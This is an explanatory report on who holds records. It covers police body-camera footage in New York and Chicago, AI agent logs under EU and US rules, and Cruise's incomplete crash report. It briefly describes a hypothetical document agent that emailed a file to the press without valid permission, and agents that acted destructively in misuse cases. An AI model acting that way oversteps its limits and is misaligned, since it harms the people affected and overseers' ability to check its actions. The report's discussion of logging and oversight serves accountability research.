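Choosing what to record is one of the powers that make up custody, so these studies are the closest that researchers have come to testing custody itself. They make it plausible that officers' discretion weakens cameras, but they don't establish how much. Some police forces are limiting that discretion anyway. After reports of excessive force, New South Wales Police committed in June 2026 to mandatory recording whenever officers use force or a police power, according to Cain (2026), in *Do body cameras change police behaviour?*

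### Is police custody to blame for the weak results?

No trial has randomised who holds the footage, for example by sending footage from randomly chosen districts to a civilian oversight agency and leaving the rest with the police. Lum and colleagues reviewed studies that compared officers who wore cameras with officers who did not. Complaint records from Chicago and New York provide some non-randomised evidence about outside access.

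The effects may be weak because officers doubt that anyone independent will ever watch the footage. But there are several other explanations, and some would apply whoever held the footage.

Officers may stop noticing the camera after a few weeks, or forget about it during a struggle. Much of the force they use is lawful, so they have no reason to avoid using it on camera. Most trials count justified and unjustified force together, so the total could fail to show a drop in unjustified force.

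A trial can also miss an effect because the control group changes too. Lum and colleagues judged such contamination likely in 24 of the 30 studies. In Washington, officers with and without cameras responded together to about a third of calls. But if the cameras had restrained everyone present, force and complaints should have fallen in both groups once the cameras arrived, and Yokum and colleagues found no such fall.

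Body cameras may have had no effect because bystanders' phones and street cameras were already deterring the conduct that cameras can deter. Yokum and colleagues looked separately at force used at night, when fewer other cameras would be filming, and again found no effect. This makes the explanation less likely, at least for Washington.

Some departments may have had little misconduct left to deter. Lum and colleagues found that complaints fell by 38 percent in places with a recent scandal or official review, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. The difference was not statistically significant, and only five studies reported such a scandal or review.

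The results may also be mixed partly because departments can review only a fraction of their video, according to Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* Giving the footage to an oversight agency with only a few investigators would not solve this problem.

Police in Aurora, Colorado, used an AI system from the company Truleo to review every minute of their officers' footage. Over six months, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 percent among 220 officers, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The figure doesn't measure use of force. Still, it suggests that officers respond when they expect someone or something to check the recording, even if the police department keeps it. This is evidence that police custody of the footage isn't the only reason cameras can fail to change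 conduct.

Custody still affected whether the reviews continued. Aurora let the one-year, $250,000 contract end, and the reviews stopped. Seattle's city council set aside the same amount for its police to keep using Truleo, but the department had not renewed the arrangement by September 2024, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). Officers can also learn what the software rewards. It gives professionalism points for using more than 25 words to explain something, so officers can raise their scores just by talking longer.

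### Benefits of footage in police hands

Footage can be useful even if it doesn't change how officers behave. Many officers like cameras because a recording can disprove a false complaint. It can also help convict an officer. Brangham and Cuevas say cameras made a difference in some cases that led to murder charges against officers, including those over the deaths of Nichols in Memphis and Eddie Irizarry in Philadelphia.

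It is less clear that cameras help in ordinary criminal cases. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site rates the police cameras tested in an Australian randomised trial as ineffective at increasing convictions or guilty pleas. Yokum and colleagues found no effect on prosecutions in Washington, but they could follow only the original arrest charges, so they lost track of any that prosecutors later changed.

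Video can also show that a case is weak, so more convictions are not the only possible benefit. Prosecutors usually rely largely on police reports when deciding whether to seek prison, and those reports can be inaccurate or biased. *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) studied the spread of cameras across North Carolina between 2014 and 2019 and found that it reduced the incarceration rate of Black people by 10.5 percent.

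This was not a randomised trial, but the effect is large, and it came in a state where the public needs a court order to obtain footage. Cameras can evidently do a lot of good without public release. But if the improvement came from prosecutors checking police reports against video, it depended on people outside the police department seeing the footage and having the power to act on it.

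## What changes when someone outside the police can see or release the footage?

American cities have given outsiders different degrees of control over police footage. Most of the evidence comparing these arrangements comes from Chicago and New York.

| Arrangement | Example | Who searches for footage | Who decides when the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company stores the files | Most US departments with cameras | The department | The department |
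| An oversight agency asks for footage | New York | The department | The department |
| An oversight agency logs in | New York's vetoed bill of 2025 | The agency and the department | The department |
| An oversight agency also releases footage | Chicago | The agency and the department | The agency, for serious incidents |
| A law sets a deadline | California; Akron, Ohio | The department | Legislators set the latest date |

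Storing footage with an outside company changes little by itself, because the city still decides who can see it. Chicago and New York both use Axon's online storage, but civilian investigators in Chicago can log in and search the footage, while those in New York have to ask the police for it.

Police can still choose what an outside agency sees when they give it a log-in. In 2021 New York's police were setting up accounts for the Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, who settles claims against the city. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Sharing Police Body Worn Camera Footage in New York City* (2021), the Comptroller's staff would see only footage that the police had flagged for a claim, and could not download it or browse the rest. This would still be quicker than waiting for a DVD.

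### Asking the police for footage

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints of police misconduct. It has been independent of the police department since 1993, but it depends on the department for evidence. For years, an investigator's written request for video went to a liaison unit and then to the department's lawyers. Someone then had to find the file without a systematic catalogue or location data from the cameras. ProPublica reports that in May 2020 the board sent 212 requests and received 33 responses. The pandemic was slowing every city agency, but the backlog predated it.

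An investigator who is told that no footage exists can't easily check. In an early 2020 analysis, the board found that this answer had been wrong in nearly one in five cases. In one investigation, according to ProPublica, the error came to light only because an officer mentioned that her camera had been on. Some of these errors were probably honest failures to find a badly labelled file, but someone outside the police can't tell those from refusals.

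The department also withheld footage it admitted having. An officer slammed a young man into the pavement, leaving him with a brain bleed, and seven body cameras captured parts of the incident. The police kept almost all of the footage from the board because some of it showed a minor's face.

An agreement in 2019 was supposed to fix these problems by letting the board's investigators sit with police staff while the staff searched for footage. But investigators who noticed unrelated misconduct in the videos could not open a case about it. The agreement also set a deadline for the police to hand over footage they had found, but no deadline for finding it. Budget cuts and the pandemic then delayed the arrangement.

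### How the time ran out in the Trawick case

Kawaski Trawick was a 32-year-old dancer and personal trainer who lived in a Bronx building that offered its tenants support, including for mental health problems. In April 2019 he locked himself out of his apartment and called 911. By the time two police officers arrived, he was back in his kitchen, cooking, and holding a serrated knife and a long stick. He repeatedly asked the officers why they had come in. The junior officer, Brendan Thompson, fired a Taser at him although his partner had said they would not. Trawick then rushed towards them. The partner pushed Thompson's gun arm down and told him not to shoot, but Thompson fired four times and killed Trawick, 112 seconds after the officers arrived.

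The cameras recorded the partner's attempts to stop the shooting, so the video was important to any disciplinary case. The review board asked for 23 videos in June 2019 and got them in January 2021, according to The City (2023). New York law normally gives the board 18 months from an incident to bring disciplinary charges, so the deadline would have been October 2020. The governor had extended legal deadlines during the pandemic, so the board still had about five months when the videos arrived. It voted for charges in June 2021, nine days after the extended deadline.

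After that, the department could discipline the officers only if their conduct amounted to a crime. The department's administrative judge had "serious doubts" about Thompson's decisions but recommended no punishment under that higher standard, and the police commissioner agreed in April 2024.

The department says the board had the footage for five months and missed the deadline (The City, 2024). That is true, and a faster board could have saved the case. But the department's investigators, who had the video from the start, took 21 months to conclude that the officers had done nothing wrong. Without the pandemic extension, the deadline would have passed about three months before the board received any footage.

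The department had also followed the rules in withholding the footage from the board. Their agreement did not allow the department to refuse or delay footage because of an internal investigation, but it made an exception for investigations by the Force Investigation Division, the unit that handles killings and serious injuries. So the exception covered the cases in which the board most needed the video. In separate litigation, a state judge ruled that the department had illegally withheld the Trawick footage from the public, ProPublica reports.

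A new agreement in December 2023 removed the exception. The police must now share footage within 90 days of a request, even in cases of killings, but they face no penalty for missing the deadline.

Faster access to footage would not guarantee discipline, because the police commissioner can still decline to punish an officer after an outside agency wins its case. Lieutenant Jonathan Rivera shot and killed Allan Feliz during a traffic stop in the Bronx in 2019. *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight* (French, 2026) reports that the police held on to the case for two years, until the normal deadline for charges had passed. The board prosecuted Rivera anyway, under the higher standard that applied after the deadline, and in 2025 the department's judge found against him and recommended firing him. Commissioner Jessica Tisch overruled the judge, and Rivera went unpunished.

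### What footage adds to an investigation

The Civilian Complaint Review Board (2025) says it can resolve far more complaints when it has video. It told the city council in November 2025 that it had reached a determination that year in 80.75 percent of complaints with footage available and in 53.71 percent of those without. A determination may clear the officer or find misconduct, while the other complaints end without either result.

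Video probably explains much of this gap, but some of it may come from differences between the complaints. If a complainant can't give the officer's name or the exact time and place, the police may not find the footage, and the board would struggle to decide the case even with other evidence. An officer who failed to record may also have been in a sudden or confused encounter that left few good witnesses. The board's percentages are not adjusted for such differences.

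Earlier figures are another reason for caution. In 2020 the board reported that it decided 76 percent of cases with footage and 37 percent without, according to Gotham Gazette. By 2025 the rate for cases without footage had risen by about 17 percentage points. Better access to video cannot explain that rise, so the mix of cases or the way the board closes them must have changed. Such changes could also affect the gap between cases with and without footage.

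These figures also measure the value of having footage, regardless of how the board got it. A log-in would help with complaints where footage exists but arrives late or not at all. The board made 2,076 requests in the first ten and a half months of 2025, but its testimony did not include how many failed or the average wait.

### New York's attempt to give investigators a log-in

In November 2025 the city council took up a bill, Int. 1451, that would have let the board search for footage itself. Citizens Union's *Memo of Support Intro 1451 2025* (2025) describes a real-time connection to the department's servers, through which the board could search footage remotely and store copies. The police could limit access only where the law required it. Jonathan Darche, the board's executive director, argued that relying on the police to decide which videos match a request undermines the board's independence,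 even when they decide correctly and in good faith.

The department's strongest objection was about sealed records. New York seals the records of many arrests that end without a conviction, to protect the people arrested. The board may see footage from a sealed case only if the person arrested agrees or a court orders it. In 2023 a police official called this an "insurmountable obstacle" to giving the board a log-in.

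The city's inspector general for the police, who works outside the police department, had already examined the problem in a 2021 Department of Investigation report. The inspector general accepted that sealing was a legal obstacle, because the police kept sealed and unsealed footage in one system, but noted that most records are not sealed. The report recommended separating sealed from unsealed footage, as the law already required, and then giving the board a log-in, with an audit trail to address privacy and security concerns. The police department rejected full access and replied that the board already had access to footage, although the board's investigators still had to ask for it.

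Int. 1451 followed the inspector general's approach and required the police to separate sealed footage. The board said it would need more money and an exemption from the sealing laws to get the full benefit. Sealing is therefore a good reason to make the board request some footage, but not all of it.

Michael Gerber, the department's head of legal matters, also told the council that the change would take years, according to an article on the website of the NYC PBA, the city's largest police union. Police officials said that no similar law existed anywhere in the country. Supporters replied that oversight agencies in Chicago, Denver, Seattle and Washington already had direct access, as Reinvent Albany's *Int. 1451-2025, Granting CCRB Direct Access to NYPD Body-Worn Camera (BWC) Footage* (2026) points out. Both claims may be right, since a city can give investigators a log-in without passing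 a law like New York's. The four cities show that direct access is practical. Gerber may also have been right about how long it would take to sort years of recordings, though by then the department had known of the recommendation for four years.

The union made a different complaint to French, that the board does not treat officers fairly and that false accusations can hurt them personally and professionally. A biased investigator with a log-in could search an officer's old videos for minor lapses. Supporters said the bill covered only footage connected to a complaint, but an investigator connected to the servers could technically see much more. An audit trail would let the department catch investigators who searched footage unrelated to a complaint. Neither an audit trail nor a change in who holds the video would settle whether the board judges officers fairly.

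The council passed the bill in December 2025, and the Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid Lauds City Council for Passage of Bill* (2025) urged Mayor Eric Adams to sign it. Adams vetoed it on 31 December, his last day in office. In January 2026 the new council overrode many of his late vetoes but let this one and two others stand. French reports that this was partly because new members did not understand what the bill would do. By late May, nobody had sponsored the bill again.

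Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced other police reforms in October, after the retirement of an officer who was facing disciplinary charges over the killing of 19-year-old Win Rozario. The police had failed to tell the review board that the officer was about to retire, which Tisch called human error. In *Mayor Mamdani Directs First Comprehensive Review of NYPD Use of Force* (2026), the NYC Mayor's Office promised $2.6 million more for the inspector general's office and said that families could have the police's final investigation reports. The plan did not offer the review board a log-in. Even so, the president of a police union dismissed it as an attempt to appease the mayor's "radical base", according to ABC News.

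Mayors have weakened the board too. ProPublica found that an aide to Bill de Blasio, mayor until the end of 2021, ordered the board to remove a direct reference to the police department from a draft passage about withheld footage. In November 2020 the board let go its policy director, Nicole Napolitano, who had campaigned internally for direct access to footage, and three colleagues who had written pointed memos about withheld video. They sued and settled. The board says it has never fired anyone for supporting direct access. In 2024 Adams reportedly asked the board's chair to resign after she criticised the delay in the Trawick case. An agency outside the police department may still depend on a mayor who wants to avoid a fight with the police.

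### Chicago's oversight agency

Chicago went further than New York because of a video that the city had tried to keep secret. In October 2014 a police officer shot and killed 17-year-old Laquan McDonald. The police said he had lunged at officers with a knife. Then a whistleblower told Craig Futterman, a law professor at the University of Chicago, that officials were covering up a video of the shooting. The video came from a dashboard camera in a police car, not a body camera. Futterman pressed for its release, but the city, under Mayor Rahm Emanuel, refused.

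A judge forced the city to publish the video about a year after the shooting. It showed McDonald walking away from the officers when one of them shot him 16 times. A folded knife lay beside him on the road. A jury later convicted the officer of murder, the police chief lost his job, and the federal government investigated the department.

Chicago also replaced its old oversight agency with the Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA), which opened in September 2017, and gave it authority over releasing footage from shootings and other serious incidents. The city committed to publish the footage within 60 days and let families see it first. An officer of the national association for civilian oversight agencies told ProPublica in early 2024 that she knew of no other civilian agency with this authority.

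At first, COPA's investigators had to file paper forms for each video. About a year after the agency opened, they could log in and search for footage themselves, which its chief of investigations called the difference between "night and day". According to *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021), the police still control the investigators' clearance, and investigators may also need police help to find the right videos.

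In early 2021, an officer answering a report of gunfire chased and fatally shot 13-year-old Adam Toledo, to whom an adult had allegedly handed a gun. The police at first called the shooting an "armed encounter". Two weeks later they released an edited version of the officer's video, with an arrow pointing to Toledo's hand and the label "Firearm".

COPA published the full footage and other records the same day, so anyone could compare the two versions, which came from the same camera. The full footage appears to show Toledo dropping the gun and raising his empty hands moments before the officer fired. The label directed viewers' attention to the gun and away from the moment after Toledo dropped it, although it was not simply false, since there had been a gun.

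In New York, people who doubted the police's edited video of the 2017 killing of Miguel Richards had to wait nearly two years for the missing footage. The department released it to a legal charity in 2019, after a judge ordered it to. The footage showed that more than three minutes passed after the shooting before anyone gave Richards medical help. By the time the department released the footage, the commissioner had already decided not to punish the officers for killing him.

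The Toledo footage did not settle what should happen to the officer. A prosecutor declined to charge him, saying he had responded to a perceived threat. COPA concluded he should not have fired and recommended dismissing him. But COPA can only recommend discipline. A separate civilian board decides, and it had not done so nearly three years after the shooting.

COPA can also release only what officers record. Chicago officers have often failed to turn on their cameras, and their union's 2023 contract limits the use of some recordings. In discipline cases, the city may not use conversations recorded after an incident or video from a camera that an officer turned on by accident. After a shooting, an officer may therefore admit a mistake to a colleague on video without risking discipline for it.

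Jamie Kalven, a journalist who helped expose the McDonald case, wants Chicago to publish footage in less than 60 days and to write its commitments into law. He also wants the city to publish everything that every officer at the scene recorded. COPA currently decides which footage is relevant, which takes an important choice away from the police but still requires the public to trust COPA.

ProPublica reported in 2024 that shootings and other uses of force by Chicago officers had fallen in recent years. Chicago changed much else about its policing after the McDonald case, so the fall can't be attributed to COPA's control over video.

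### Did video change the outcome of complaints in Chicago?

Chicago introduced body cameras district by district across its 22 police districts between June 2016 and December 2017. Çubukçu and colleagues estimated how the cameras affected complaints by comparing outcomes in each district before and after its cameras arrived with outcomes in districts that had none yet. They studied 2,117 complaints from 2013 to 2020, all investigated by COPA or its predecessor, excluding those about domestic violence and incidents in custody.

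Investigators can reach four findings. They "sustain" a complaint if the evidence supports it and the officer acted improperly. They call it "not sustained" if there is too little evidence either way, "unfounded" if the complaint is false, and "exonerated" if the officer did what the complainant described but broke no rule. Without cameras, investigators sustained 15.4 percent of complaints. Cameras raised the chance of a sustained finding by an estimated 9.9 percentage points, an increase of nearly two-thirds.

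The effect did not appear in the first three months. That makes sense, because the researchers knew the dates of the complaints but not of the incidents, and some early complaints would have concerned encounters from before the cameras arrived. They found no sign that trends in the districts had differed before then.

Cameras seem to have helped Black complainants in particular. Before cameras, 53 percent of their complaints ended for lack of evidence, compared with 38 percent of white complainants'. Afterwards, the figures were 18 and 16 percent. The estimated reduction was about 16 percentage points larger for Black complainants than for white ones. White complainants were still more likely to have a complaint sustained, at 45 percent compared with 31 percent.

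However, the fall in inconclusive findings may have had other causes. After the researchers adjusted for changes over time and other differences, their main estimate of the cameras' effect on these findings was no longer statistically significant. COPA also replaced the older agency partway through 2017, in the middle of the roll-out, and the researchers' model adjusts for each calendar year as a whole, not for changes within a year. Some of the rise in sustained complaints could therefore be due to the new investigators rather than new evidence. The data also don't include whether a camera recorded any particular incident.

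The study measures the effect of introducing cameras, not of changing who holds the footage. Outside investigators handled the complaints both before and after the cameras arrived. COPA got its log-in for the whole city at once, when every district already had cameras, so comparing districts can't show what the log-in added. The results are good evidence that video helps outside investigators who can get it, but they don't show how much worse those investigators would have done if they had still had to file paper forms for it.

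### Deadlines for release

A deadline limits a department's choice of when to publish footage and doesn't require another agency to search it. California's 45-day and Akron's one-week deadlines are legal requirements, while Seattle's 72-hour and Chicago's 60-day deadlines are policies, which are usually easier to change. None of these deadlines alone guarantees that the public gets the whole recording.

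New York's experience suggests that a deadline achieves little if nothing happens when the police miss it. In March 2026 Mamdani and Tisch announced that the police must release footage of certain critical incidents within 30 days. The department previously had no fixed timeline, according to *New NYPD Body Camera Policy Establishes 30-Day Deadline to Release Footage* (Vince, 2026). The rule formalised an existing practice, according to *NYPD tightens bodycam policy to 30-day release of most critical incident videos* (Putman).

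The city had already set this deadline in *Mayor de Blasio Announces New Body Camera Footage Policy* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2020), which required the police to release all footage of such incidents within 30 days, effective immediately. That policy replaced an even weaker one, which gave the commissioner 30 days to decide whether to release anything. The NYPD later described 30 days as its normal practice, with exceptions for complex investigations, court orders and families who needed time to watch the video first.

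Vince's description is closer to what the department did than to what it had promised. An internal order let the police withhold footage because of the law or department policy, and up to the end of 2023 they had almost never met the 30-day limit. Tisch became commissioner in November 2024, so the practice she formalised may have improved on her predecessors'.

The 2026 rule also seems narrower than the old one. De Blasio's policy covered any shot that hit or could have hit someone. The new rule, as Putman describes it, covers shootings in which an officer hits someone, and other force that causes death or serious injury. A shot that narrowly misses a bystander would no longer trigger the deadline, though the commissioner may choose to release more.

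Ordinary requests for footage also have a legal deadline, under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The NYC Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025) found that the police took more than a year to produce footage in 20 percent of cases. People who appealed got footage 97 percent of the time. This suggests that the police had little reason to withhold most of that footage, and that people who gave up or did not know how to appeal went without video they had a right to see.

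No one has yet published a count of how often the police have met the 2026 deadline. In one case they published video well within it, 15 days after officers shot at someone in Manhattan on 9 April. The NYPD said in *Release of Body Worn Camera Footage from an Officer Involved Shooting* (2026) that the video included available evidence from before and during the incident, and was meant to give a clear view of its "totality". The department had used almost the same words in 2017 to describe the Richards video, which stopped when the officers fired.

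## Who holds agent logs now, and what does the law require?

The United States has built up a decade of state laws, court rulings and city agreements about police footage. Far fewer rules cover agent logs, and the most detailed ones, in the European Union, do not apply until December 2027. For now, who holds the logs depends mostly on who runs the software and what the contracts allow.

### Four places to look for a record

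In Zhao's invented case, a firm's document agent emailed a file to an outside press address without valid permission. A client who wanted to know what happened could look for records in four places.

| Record | Who can switch it off, edit it or delete it | Who can refuse access | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | The operator | The operator | As long as the operator chooses |
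| Model provider's record of requests | The provider; some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing | The provider | Up to 30 days by default at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| The operator's other systems, such as its mail gateway | The operator's IT staff | The operator | As long as the operator chooses |
| Systems of whoever received the email | The recipient | The recipient | As long as the recipient chooses |

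The operator usually has most control over the harness log, even if another company stores it. Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, according to the company's *API and data retention*. Customers who host these agents themselves also store the transcripts. Either way, the customer decides when to delete a transcript, much as police departments do with footage on Axon's servers.

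The authorization server's log had no record of permission for that email, which contradicted the firm's claim that a person approves every external email. But the firm controls that log too, and its managers could order staff to delete it.

Neither the operator nor the model's provider controls the press office's mail server. The server's log could show that the email arrived, and the firm could not change that log. But the press office might refuse to help, and its server would have no record of who approved the email or what instructions the agent had. The client would also need to know whom to ask, and the recipient's address might appear only in the firm's own logs. Some agent actions, such as deleting a file on the firm's own drive, leave no outside trace.

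### What the model providers keep

The text that a harness sends to a model on the provider's servers usually includes the results of the agent's earlier actions. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses, and the output of classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious content. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Both companies make exceptions, for example when the law requires longer storage.

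Some operators can arrange, before anything has gone wrong, for the provider to keep no copy of their prompts and responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company does not retain them after processing a request.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to zero retention for their most capable models. With its Fable 5 model, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule, even for customers who previously had zero retention. It had seen attempted misuse ranging from fraud to cyberattacks in which agents acted destructively on their own, and some cases involved stolen customer credentials. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that retention was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic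 requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI kept zero retention and previewed a system meant to strengthen safeguards across several interactions under that policy.

Anthropic had tried to reassure customers by telling them that every time its staff looked at retained data, the access was recorded in a log that staff could not suppress or modify. Businesses still objected, and Anthropic changed its policy, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The company planned to store the data in cloud infrastructure that only the customer controls, and to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until that was ready.

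The dispute was about security and confidentiality, not about giving the records to people whom an agent might harm. The outcome still matters to them, because the provider's copy may be the only transcript outside the operator's control. A system that detects attacks as they happen can protect people without keeping a transcript, but nobody can use such a system a year later to find out what an agent did.

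The provider also has a conflict of interest, since an investigation may find that its model was at fault. And it does not always have a copy of the logs, because an operator can download an open-weight model, whose files are public, and run it on its own servers without sending the model's maker anything.

### The EU's logging rules

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. They also include AI in certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that summarises files and sends emails would probably fall outside both lists. If so, the firm in Zhao's case would not have to keep a log under these rules.

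The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, so the exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

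The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A hiring agent has no such list, so its developer has considerable freedom to decide which events are relevant.

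Even a detailed log of events may not show what went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI systems, for instance in delegation or oversight. A log may show that a manager clicked "approve" but not what information the manager had seen.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers what a system must be able to record, while Articles 19 and 26 cover how long logs must be kept. Under Article 19, reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 19*, the system's provider must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the Act's word for operators. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws can change the period. For example, data-protection law may require earlier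 deletion. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six months as a baseline for companies' retention schedules.

Suppose an employer's hiring agent rejects an applicant on 1 March 2028. The employer built the agent on another company's model, and that company deletes its record of the agent's requests by the end of March. This does not necessarily break Article 19, which binds the provider of the high-risk system, not every company that supplies a model. The employer must normally keep its own log until at least the start of September. If the applicant first suspects discrimination in October, both records may be gone.

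Articles 19 and 26 set a longer minimum retention period than the 90 days Illinois requires for police footage. But unlike the Illinois law, they don't extend that minimum after a complaint.

Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to give the competent authority access to the logs under its control on a reasoned request (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities but does not specifically mention access to logs. Access on request resembles New York's arrangement for police footage, in which investigators have to ask the organisation they are investigating. An authority may not know what to ask for until it learns of a problem.

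Incident reports may help with that. Deployers must immediately tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident they identify. The provider must report it within 15 days of either company learning of it, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. But the 15 days start only when one of the companies notices the incident. If that takes three months, a model provider that keeps logs for 30 days may already have deleted its copy.

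### Stronger powers for the AI Office

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, more power over some systems. It supervises most systems in which the same company or corporate group developed both the agent and the general-purpose model inside it. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, including agents built on another developer's model.

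The AI Office can order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records in any medium, and seal them during an inspection. The Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before opening a formal investigation.

A company may decline a simple request for information, but it must comply with a formal decision requiring that information. If it doesn't, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The Office can also fine companies for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

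These powers are stronger than those of New York's review board, which cannot punish the police for handing over footage late. They also give companies a reason not to falsify logs. But the office has to decide to use them, and it cannot copy a log that a company lawfully deleted before receiving an order.

The powers also give the public little access to logs. The AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. It publishes its decisions, including company names and any penalties, taking confidentiality into account. None of the logging articles gives an injured person a right to the log, though EU data-protection law lets people ask for personal data about themselves.

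### Questions the Act leaves open

The Act requires automatic recording but does not specify whose software must do it, so an agent's own harness can write the only log. Zhao notes that Article 12 also leaves open which records would settle a particular claim, such as the firm's claim about human approval. A company could therefore have a compliant log and still be unable to prove what it tells its customers.

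The condition that logs be under a company's control leaves another gap, because the articles don't specify how much access amounts to control. For example, an employer might use a hiring agent on a vendor's platform under a contract that gives it a summary of each decision but no access to the full log. The employer can then argue that the log is outside its control. If a third company stores the log for the vendor, the vendor may make the same argument. Authorities might reject both arguments.

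The logging articles also do not require that tampering leave a trace. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered it undetected. An agent's own account of its actions scores 0. A log under the provider's control scores 1, because the provider could alter it undetected but the agent could not. Higher scores require protections such as an outside witness to the log. A company could meet the Act's logging rules with evidence that scores 1.

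These articles also do not require anyone outside the provider and the deployer to hold a copy of the logs, or even a hash that would reveal later changes. An authority that receives a log on request may therefore have no earlier version to compare it with.

### Reports and audits in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make similar reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

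An incident report is the developer's own account of what happened. Police in Montgomery also gave reporters their account of Joseph Pettaway's death, but his family had to sue to see the recording that could confirm or refute it. A duty to report incidents promptly makes it harder to hide that something happened, but it does not give anyone outside the company the log they would need to check the report.

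Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will probably need to see some internal records, but examining a developer once a year is very different from holding the logs of every business that uses its models.

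Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale shows why the auditor's independence may not be enough. They also grade who controls the auditor, and a separate firm paid by the company it audits scores 2 out of 3. An audit's overall score is the lowest of its individual scores, so an audit that rests on logs the company could have altered scores no more than 1, however honest the auditor is.

All three laws target companies that develop advanced models. A hospital or law firm that merely runs an agent built on such a model has no duty under them to report an incident or undergo an audit. Yet in many deployments the operator holds the most complete log.

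### Standards and voluntary principles

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. The international project ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has formally recognised a harmonised European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Most companies would then have good reason to follow it even though it is voluntary. If such a standard called for tamper-evident logs, these logs could become normal practice without a change in the Act.

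The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying several parts of the Act, including Articles 12 and 26. These could clarify which events a hiring agent should record, or when a log counts as under a company's control.

Zhao examined guidance current in September 2026 and found that a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covered documentation for datasets and models but left whole AI systems to future work. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force requires tamper-evident audit records, but it has no legal force. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the document agent had sent an email, but not that the email went to the press.

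The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, also includes auditability among its ten principles for managing AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so its call for detailed logging has support inside the companies that would have to do it. But the principles are not binding, and Bengio and colleagues note that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them. They spread responsibility for managing agents' risks across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, but they give the deployer the job of protecting the log. A company could therefore follow their advice and still hold the evidence about its own agent.

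## What has happened when companies held the records of their own automated systems?

No one has surveyed agent logs the way ProPublica counted police footage, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Two of the best documented cases involve cars, because crashes bring in police, regulators and courts.

A company's public account may leave out a record because the company is hiding it, because staff failed to find it, or because the company lawfully chose not to publish it or never to create it. An outsider can't easily tell these cases apart.

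### Cruise's report on a crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's system did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise had video of the dragging and a legal duty to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show the video, but a technical fault prevented the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon,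 Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although it was required to cover events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash.

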